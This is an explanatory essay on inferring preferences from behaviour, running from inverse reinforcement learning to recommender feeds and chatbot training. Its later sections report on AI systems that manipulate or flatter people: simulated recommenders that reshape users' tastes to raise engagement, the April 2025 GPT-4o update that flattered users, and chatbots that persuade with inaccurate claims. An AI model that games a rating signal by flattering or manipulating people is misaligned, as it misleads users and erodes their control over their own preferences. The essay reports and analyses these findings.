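Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and a program learns to score highly by trial and error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows what numbers to use for scrambling an egg. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed reversing the process, so that the program watches someone who can already do the task and looks for rewards that would explain that person's behaviour.

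The researcher first lists the states a person can be in. For a dinner guest, a state might record how full he is and how much stew is left. The researcher then lists the actions the guest can take in each state, such as taking another plate or stopping, and the probability that each action leads to each later state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state.

Since an action can have later consequences, the program adds up all the rewards that follow from it. It usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor once for each step of delay. Suppose a third plate gives the guest 2 units of pleasure now and 3 units of discomfort five hours later, with a discount factor of 0.9 an hour. The discomfort counts for 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.8, so the plate is worth about 0.2 to him. Researchers call this total Q.

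The program also needs a choice model, an assumption about how Q turns into behaviour. The simplest is that people always take the action with the highest Q, but then one careless choice would rule out the correct reward function. Many programs therefore use a noisy model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(βQ):

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here s is the state and a is the action whose probability we want. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. "Exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The sum on the bottom runs over every available action a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. β is a positive number that sets how closely the person's choices follow Q. If one of two options is better by 2 units, the person takes it 73 per cent of the time when β is 0.5, 88 per cent when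 β is 1, and almost always when β is 3. As β approaches 0, the probability of taking the better option approaches 50 per cent.

Finally, the program tries a reward function, calculates how probable the recorded choices would be under it, and keeps adjusting the function's numbers until it can hardly raise that probability any further.

Economists reached nearly the same formula separately, and Rawat and Rust compare the two traditions. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects them. If a guest takes the smaller portion 12 per cent of the time, he may have had a big lunch on those days. Artificial intelligence researchers often treat the same 12 per cent as mistakes. The two versions can fit the data equally well, but they differ on whether giving him the larger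 portion on those days would help him or make him overeat.

The method can work on a very large scale. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But to recommend routes, researchers only have to predict which roads people will want to take, and they can often do that without knowing why.

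### A diner with two possible motives

Suppose a diner chooses between a large and a small portion at every meal and takes the large one 88 per cent of the time. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, the inferred reward for the large portion is higher than for the small one by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

He may enjoy the extra food, and value it at 2. Or he may not care about it at all, but believe that it will keep up his strength for the next day's work, and value that strength at 2. Suppose the belief is false, and a doctor convinces him of this while nothing else changes.

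| | Value of the extra food | Value of the strength he expects | Takes the large portion before | Takes it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys the food | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| He has a false belief | 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Some of each | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |

Watching more meals before the doctor's visit can't distinguish these explanations, because any given sequence of choices has the same probability under each of them. A few weeks of meals after the visit are enough to distinguish them. If the diner takes the large portion at 10 of the next 20 meals, that record is more than 5,000 times as probable if he had only the false belief as it is if he simply enjoys the food.

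The test works only if the doctor changes the diner's belief and nothing else. If the diner doesn't believe the doctor, he will keep taking large portions, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he enjoys them. If he believes the doctor but becomes embarrassed to be seen overeating, he may take less even though he likes the food. If he was taught that large meals are manly, rather than that they make him strong, no doctor can correct him with a fact about the body. Epicurus would still call that an empty desire, but the program would have to count it as something the diner values.

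The formula also contains only the product of β and the advantage. An advantage of 4 with β at 0.5 gives the same 88 per cent, so an observer can't tell from these choices whether the diner cares a lot and chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully.

A program that doesn't represent people's beliefs can mistake the effects of those beliefs for preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model leaves out relevant facts about a person's situation, the reward it learns can reflect the person's beliefs and constraints. For example, a commuter who has never heard of a shortcut might seem to dislike it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the related problem of predicting which actions an agent might take in new conditions when the observer is unsure how the agent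 thinks the world works.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Ng and Russell recognised from the start that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives every outcome a reward of 0 fits anything a person does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the all-zero function, but it is a convention for choosing one candidate, and the person's actual reward function may not produce such a wide margin.

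Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and neither does giving the guest 5 points whenever he sits down at the table and taking them back, adjusted for discounting, whenever he gets up.

Other differences matter when conditions change. Suppose a man regularly orders soup at a restaurant where it arrives hot nine times out of ten. He may value hot soup at 10 and cold soup at 0, or he may value soup at 9 whatever its temperature. Either way, soup is worth 9 to him on average, so he orders it equally often. If he values the salad at 7, he will usually choose soup. At another restaurant, the soup is cold half the time. If he cares about heat, soup there is worth only 5 to him on average, and he should switch to salad. If he doesn't, he should keep ordering soup.

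In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much of this ambiguity remains under the three most common choice models. The first assumes that people choose perfectly, the second is the noisy formula, and the third assumes that people give up some reward to keep their behaviour varied. For all three, they found that the ambiguity does no harm if the learned rewards are used in the environment where the data came from, but nobody can guarantee good results in a new one.

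This ambiguity limits the most ambitious uses of the method. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used Danish car buyers' behaviour under very high taxes on new cars to estimate what they wanted, then predicted what they would do under lower taxes. Denmark had changed those taxes so little that the researchers had little past evidence to consult and had to rely on their assumptions about how buyers choose. An observer predicting the soup eater's order at the second restaurant would have to do the same. Watching people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. For example, the soup eater's orders at both restaurants would show whether he cares about heat.

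### When the choice model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate also studied what happens when the observer is slightly wrong about this. They found that the common choice models are robust to some errors, but that even a small mistake about the discount factor, or about where actions lead, can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards.

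An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can also infer the wrong values, as the guest with the third plate shows. He gets 2 units of pleasure from eating it and 3 units of discomfort at bedtime, five hours later, which he discounts by a factor of 0.9 an hour. An observer who knows about the 2 units of pleasure but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can explain the same choices only by estimating the discomfort at about 1.9 units. The observer would underestimate how much a bad night bothers him because they underestimate how heavily he discounts anything five hours away.

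The program can infer the wrong values when the diner is mistaken about where actions lead, as with the false belief that large portions make people stronger. If the observer knows that they don't, and assumes that the diner knows it too, the program will attribute the whole advantage of 2 to the food. The observer is right about nutrition but gets the diner's values wrong by assuming that the diner has the same beliefs.

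*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving a choice model either by adding known biases by hand or by learning them from data. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) took the first approach, writing programs that compared several possible explanations of a choice, including false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand. In one example, a man on his way to a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop. A standard program would infer that he prefers doughnuts. But he had passed up a nearer branch of the same shop, which makes more sense if he wanted the café and gave in to temptation when he reached the second shop. Their program can infer this only because they included temptation among the possible explanations.

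A person's mistakes can help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer knows how the person tends to err. A perfectly rational diner always takes the larger portion, whether he prefers it slightly or strongly, so his choices reveal only which portion he prefers. If a diner makes mistakes more often when little is at stake, how often he chooses the larger portion also reveals how strongly he prefers it. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021) simulated many kinds of irrational behaviour and found that an observer with the right model of the irrationality can sometimes learn more from it than from rational behaviour, but an observer with the wrong model can make large errors in inferring the reward function.

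Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases instead of listing them. They trained a neural network to imitate the way a person plans, and used it to infer rewards. This required either tasks where the researchers already knew the rewards or an initial assumption that people plan fairly well. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with the approach.

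### Learning values and biases together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program cannot work out both a person's values and their biases from a record of their behaviour, however large, without further assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns rewards into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. To give the observer every advantage, they assume he already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. He only has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

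Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner that turns rewards into behaviour could ignore the rewards and produce that behaviour anyway. Three extreme explanations of the guest's behaviour show how little the evidence rules out.

| What the guest wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome scores 0 | He does what he does whatever the rewards are |
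| To do exactly what he does, which always scores 1 | He picks the action with the highest score |
| To avoid exactly what he does, which always scores −1 | He picks the action with the lowest score |

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations like these by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program containing the true explanation of the guest, with his real values and all his biases, can compute what he would do in any situation. A few more lines of code can give that action the highest score and add a planner that picks the action with the highest score. The result is the explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does, which can never be much longer than the true one. The same holds for the other two, so all three are close to the shortest explanations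 possible.

We can get an explanation about as short as the true one by reversing the sign of every reward and assuming a planner that aims for the lowest total instead of the highest. The guest who loves stew and mostly gets what he loves is then described as hating stew and mostly getting what he hates. Rubinstein and Salant imagined someone who always picks what makes him least happy, and simplicity gives us no reason to think the guest isn't such a person.

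These results assume a sensible programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgments about what counts as irrational differ between cultures, and even within the same person on different occasions. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might rule out the three explanations in the table, but it still wouldn't distinguish the guest who loves stew from the guest who hates it.

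None of this matters to someone who only wants to predict the guest's behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the pair, notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But a machine meant to help the guest must decide whether to bring him stew or take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, the guest's behaviour is consistent with some reward function on which the machine falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

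The result also affects the test with the doctor. The diner's switch from 88 to 50 per cent is evidence of a false belief only if we assume that he wants the same things before and after the visit and chooses in much the same way. Otherwise he might value large portions at 2 until a doctor mentions them and at 0 from then on. Those values would be strange, but they would fit his behaviour perfectly.

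### What the extra assumptions do

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, because they concern which values and ways of choosing are reasonable, and no observation can supply them. The noisy-choice formula already includes one such assumption, that β is positive, which means that people are more likely to choose what is better for them. If β were −1, an advantage of −2 would also give 88 per cent, and the diner would be taking large portions because he dislikes them. Few people would object to ruling this out.

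Other assumptions are more open to dispute. The modeller has to decide whether the man's attraction to the doughnut shop is part of what he values or a bias that leads him away from what he values. Evans and colleagues treated it as a bias, but someone who loves doughnuts might say that the plan to eat vegetables was the mistake.

People infer what others want from their behaviour all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions that we didn't learn from watching behaviour alone. They illustrate the problem with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think, given the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his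 confidence, that he must have the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two aims are exact opposites in this situation.

If we could read Alice's mind like a computer program, we might see whether she was calculating the odds from the cards or judging Bob's confidence, but we would still have to know which of her thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob. It would be more practical to watch her play when she already knows what Bob holds, since someone who wants his money will then fold a losing hand. Like the test with the doctor, this assumes that her aims don't change when her information does.

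*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 result for the claim that we can't infer preferences from behaviour alone. This is right if "alone" means without any assumptions about how people choose. With such assumptions, we can learn a great deal about preferences from behaviour, and the dispute is then about whether the assumptions are true.

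### Ratings of chatbot answers

The most common use of these ideas is now training chatbots. Companies show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, then fit a reward function to their choices and train the chatbot to score highly on it. They usually assume that people choose according to the noisy formula, with two options and β set to 1.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat inferring a reward function as a problem of cause and effect. They ask how people would rate an answer if one feature of it, such as its length, were different. They show that ratings are enough to work out the difference in reward between two answers to the same question if three conditions hold. Each person's rating must be the one they would give to the answers they were shown. No hidden factor can affect both which answers people see and how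 they rate them. Every combination of question and answers must have some chance of coming up.

Ordinary data often violate the second condition, because people rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. Doctors ask more technical questions than other people and may also prefer more technical answers. A program could then predict that everyone who asks about medicine wants technical answers.

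Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a well-known set of ratings of chatbot answers. Some raters had asked for help with ordinary tasks and judged how helpful the answers were. Others had tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmful they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) had already added artificial ratings that swapped the standards, judging each group's conversations by the other group's standard. A reward model trained without these swapped examples did well on new examples of the original kind, but it agreed with the swapped ratings just under 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The models improved as the training data included more swapped examples. A model that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had designed to ignore the type of question did better still, except when the training data included no swapped examples.

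In another experiment, simulated raters judged answers on truth and on following instructions, giving the second three times as much weight. When the two qualities nearly always went together in the training data, the model was right about 68 per cent of the time on similar examples, but only 58 per cent of the time on examples where they did not go together. When the qualities were unrelated in the training data, the model was right 64.5 per cent of the time on that second kind of example.

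Better data of this kind would show what makes people choose an answer, but not whether they choose it because of a false belief. A rater may prefer long answers because he thinks they took more research. If researchers randomly assign answers of different lengths, they can establish that length raises his ratings, but they would find the same effect in a rater who simply likes to read. To distinguish these raters, they would have to tell each one how accurate the answers are and ask him to rate them again.

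### Testing for a bias by intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a test can work. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Each option has a fixed probability of success. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Some people in the model misperceive results at a constant rate. For example, a man might try two cafés that serve good lunches 40 and 80 per cent of the time, and remember half of his bad lunches as good. He will think the rates are 70 and 90 per cent. Someone with a perfect memory, in a town where those are the true rates, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no record of their choices, however long, is enough to tell these two people apart. In simulations, the researchers' best classifiers were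 right half the time, no better than guessing.

Other people in the model have a confirmation bias: the surer they are that an option is good, the more readily they overlook its failures, so they can get stuck on a poor option forever. The observer can detect the bias by making the option fail several times in a row. Someone without the bias gives up on it, while someone with the bias keeps choosing it. In the simulations, about 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two kinds of person fairly reliably. The test doesn't work for every bias. If someone sometimes mistakes a success for a failure but always recognises a failure, the observer learns nothing by making the option fail.

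This matters for the diner because people often hold on to what they were taught. If he believes that large portions keep him strong, he may notice the days when he ate well and felt strong, and forget the others. He may then forget the doctor's remark too. His choices would stay at 88 per cent, and the observer would record that he loves food. One conversation isn't enough for the observer to rule out a false belief in someone with a confirmation bias.

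Biechy and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users. Real people's biases may come and go, and their tastes may change during the test. They also point out that anyone who met 16 failures in a row would probably get annoyed and leave, which an observer could mistake for a change of belief. They think researchers should never fabricate results, and should run such tests only with people's consent, when little is at stake, and with evidence that people can check. The diner could agree to eat small portions for a month and record how much work he gets done.

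## Feeds and chat assistants that change the preferences they learn from

A social media feed can change the preferences it learns from, whereas counting how many plates of stew a diner eats normally doesn't change his taste for it. The feed selects what a person sees, records what he clicks on, and uses the record to select again. If a month of quarrelsome posts gives him a taste for quarrels, his clicks will show the taste but not where it came from. A chat assistant can create the same problem if its developer trains it on users' ratings and its answers change what users rate highly.

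### What people click on and what they say they want

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. This treated engagement as a revealed preference, so lingering on a tweet counted as a sign that the user wanted to see more like it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ranking with what users said they wanted.

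The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in shuffled order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Someone who follows angry people gets angry tweets in both sets, so the comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow.

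The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18.

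Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, time spent and survey answers therefore seem to conflict, as choices and prices did for the two bets. However, those experiments measured time on the whole site, and people may have stayed for content other than political tweets.

Milli and her colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. From each person's twenty or so tweets, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want also reflects what they have learned, since someone whose friends taught him to despise the other party may sincerely ask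 for tweets that mock it. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal, with no increase in tweets from the reader's own side. But both versions chose from only about twenty tweets per person, so neither shows what a whole platform would look like if it ranked this way.

### Turning a feed on and off

The audit recorded each person's feed at one moment, so it couldn't show whether the ranking changed anyone. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this with an experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked feed or a chronological one and paid them to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people.

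Among people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, those who switched to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and dislike of the other party didn't measurably change. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no measurable effect on any of these opinions.

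Part of the explanation seems to be whom people followed. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and some people who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, about 12 per cent of those who had switched to it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after they turn the ranking off, so it still affects what they see in the chronological feed. Milli and her colleagues used the list of accounts a user follows as a record of the user's own choices, but the ranking had helped to shape that list.

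The two groups may also have differed from the start. X made the ranked feed the default, so the quarter of participants who used the chronological feed may have been unusual, and perhaps easier to influence. Even so, the experiment suggests another possible explanation for an earlier result. During the 2020 election, researchers replaced ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and detected no effect on political attitudes. The ranking may have had no influence, or it may have already changed people's attitudes in ways that lasted after it stopped.

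### Recommenders that gain by changing tastes

X's ranking could shift opinions even if X gained nothing from the shift. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the further possibility that a recommender gets more engagement by making people easier to please. They used simulated users because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly.

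Each simulated user had a taste for certain content and chose items by a version of the noisy formula from the previous section. Tastes drifted towards whatever users expected the feed to satisfy, so someone who expected a feed full of football might come to like football. The researchers made users with certain tastes choose more predictably than others. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it could gain by moving users towards those tastes.

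One recommender optimised only for engagement with the next item. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over time. A third did the same but was penalised for recommending things that users wouldn't have liked with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under a random feed. The table shows the total value of what users chose, judged in three ways.

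| Recommender | By the user's taste at the time | By the user's original taste | By the taste a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the one that considered only the next item. But the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. A company that measured only engagement would have considered this recommender the best of the three. The penalty prevented most of the shift in tastes but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

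The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from changing people's tastes, so the simulation shows how this could happen, but not that any real company's recommender does it. The third recommender's high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising because it was trained on those measures. A random feed is also a debatable stand-in for having no feed, since a person who sees random posts for a month may pick up tastes from them too.

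### When the reward function can change

In the methods of the previous section, a person has one fixed reward function, and what a machine does can change only the person's circumstances. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model adds a variable θ, which stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The model then gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind together:

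T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the current situation, a is the machine's action, and s′ and θ′ are the results. The machine can now alter the person's reward function, just as it can alter the amount of stew left in the pot.

The machine still needs a rule for adding up rewards, and the rule has to specify which θ to use in evaluating them. Suppose an app will show a man one kind of video for two evenings. At the start, he values an evening of nature documentaries at 5, comedies at 4, and people shouting at each other at −4. Documentaries don't change his tastes. After one evening of comedies, he understands the running jokes and values comedies at 8. After one evening of shouting, he is hooked and values shouting at 10.

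| What the app shows | By his initial preferences | By his preferences on each evening | By his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 5 + 5 = **10** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Comedies | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 8 = **12** | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Shouting | −4 − 4 = −8 | −4 + 10 = 6 | 10 + 10 = **20** |

His initial preferences favour documentaries, his preferences on each evening favour comedies, and his final preferences favour shouting. In the last column, even the first evening of shouting is worth 10, although he hated it at the time. The app has all his exact reward functions, so this isn't a problem of identifiability, and more data about him wouldn't solve it. Carroll and his colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

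They compare eight rules for choosing what the machine should do, and find that each can go wrong.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | The person's at each step | It can pay to turn him into someone easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end, about every step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start, about every step | It can hold him to views he would have outgrown, or make him miserable later |
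| Natural change | The person's as it would have developed without the machine | The machine can't help him do better than that, and may still change him badly |
| No influence | The person's at each step, but the machine must leave his preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often the machine may do nothing at all |
| Next step only | The person's now, about the next step | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the machine is less useful |
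| One correct standard | Whichever preferences the designer considers right | Somebody must choose them, and pursuing them can still change him badly |
| No version worse off | That of every version of him that could come about | The versions may disagree so much that only doing nothing is allowed |

The initial rule can lead a machine to change someone's preferences, even though a machine that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and his colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it, and would score each further step of that life at −10. A machine that follows his initial preferences will change them by pushing him into poetry, and will then keep him there. The natural-change rule fails in the same way, because without the machine Derek would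 have gone on wanting to be a poet.

The initial rule can also preserve a bad influence. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Once he believes them, he scores each one at 100, so under the moment-by-moment rule the machine persuades him to believe them whenever it has at least three steps. Under the initial rule, if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the machine learns his preferences, the machine keeps showing them to him. If he later comes to doubt them by chance, it will try to persuade him again.

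A machine that considers only the next step won't make such long plans, but it may still choose clickbait, which gets attention now but later makes people trust the site less. Planning further ahead would let the machine account for that loss of trust, but would also give it time to influence people in slower ways, so no single planning horizon is safe in every case.

The rule that no version should be worse off comes closest to a guarantee. It rejects any plan that some possible version of the person would consider worse than the machine doing nothing. This would stop the app from showing the man two evenings of shouting, if he values an evening without the app at 0. But it could also block the documentaries, if a version of him that loves shouting would find them worse than an evening without the app.

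These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and his colleagues point out that people often do an acceptable job of helping friends whose preferences are changing, without any general theory. They conclude that designers must either limit a machine to what is clearly beneficial, which may be very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

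### Training a chatbot on ratings

A reward model is a reward function that a developer fits to people's ratings. It can also score answers that nobody has rated, and the developer uses these scores to make the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Raters judge a chat assistant's answer after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues compare this method to judging by the preferences a person ends up with. An answer can therefore get a higher rating by changing the rater's opinion as they read. A correct answer may get a high rating, but so may one that flatters the rater, sounds authoritative or leaves out an awkward fact.

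### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

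OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, based on things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make flattery worse in some cases.

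OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on the standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this, and it released the update because of the users' response. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, so an update that made the model more pleasing would naturally pass.

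OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when its metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

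Measuring long-term satisfaction would probably expose an assistant whose flattery people tire of, but it wouldn't expose one that changes what satisfies them. Carroll and his colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health because that works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and gives the assistant the highest rating.

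OpenAI wrote these accounts about its own mistake, and they don't include an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up signal. They support the claim that ratings can reward flattery, but not a precise estimate of how much the ratings contributed. They also don't report whether a few days of flattery changed what anyone wanted.

They also describe OpenAI's practice in May 2025. Even then, human ratings were one influence among several, and developers had other methods, such as having a model judge answers against written principles, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. It is uncertain how much weight the leading developers give to human ratings in 2026. OpenAI's account lists kinds of signals but not their weights, which largely determine how a model behaves.

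### Persuasion in a single conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a chatbot can change people's opinions. AI models and human persuaders argued for the same British policy positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

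The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were poor at noticing which persuaders made things up.

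The effect extended to charitable donations. In a separate experiment, some participants talked about Save the Children with an AI model or a professional fundraiser, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked with a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked with the model gave about 21 pence more.

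Other experiments find that chatbots can persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Findings are mixed on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps. One study found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

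As with the Brazilian novelas, people who change their opinions in such a trial may have changed their beliefs and not their values. Someone who starts to support a policy because a chatbot said it would shorten hospital queues may have wanted shorter queues all along. The importance of factual claims in these conversations suggests that much of the change was in beliefs, but the researchers didn't test this by correcting the claims.

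Most of the change also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policy positions, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

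A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one short conversation is still notable. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might accumulate many such shifts, or later conversations might add little or cancel one another out. The follow-up can't show which, because it measured the effect of single experiments on paid volunteers. The experiment with X's feed lasted seven weeks, and Twitter's audit had no follow-up. None of these studies compared people who had used the same assistant for years with similar people who hadn't, or measured whether they had come to care about different things. It also hasn't been shown that training on ratings, rather than an instruction to persuade, would produce such lasting changes.

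### Teachers, friends and markets

People who worry about machines that shape preferences have to explain why they worry less about everyone else who does it. Families in the Mexican village Rozin studied kept serving chili, and their children came to like it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the examples of schools that teach tolerance and public health services that try to change people's desire to smoke. Those institutions shape preferences on purpose, and many people think they should. An objection to influence in itself would also apply to good teachers.

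The formal model supports this objection. The numbers for the man and the shouting could also describe a child who hates violin practice on the first evening (−4) and loves it on the second (10). In the child's case, most people would side with the final preferences. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of Bob that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. The difference between the man and the child must come from something the model leaves out, such as what shouting and violin practice do for a person.

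A violin teacher succeeds if the pupil learns to play, which other people can check by listening. If a company judges its feed by engagement, the feed succeeds when people keep watching, whatever that does to them. In this respect a feed differs from a good teacher, but not from a casino or a television network that depends on its audience figures. Markets gave businesses a reason to cultivate profitable tastes long before anyone trained a recommender system.

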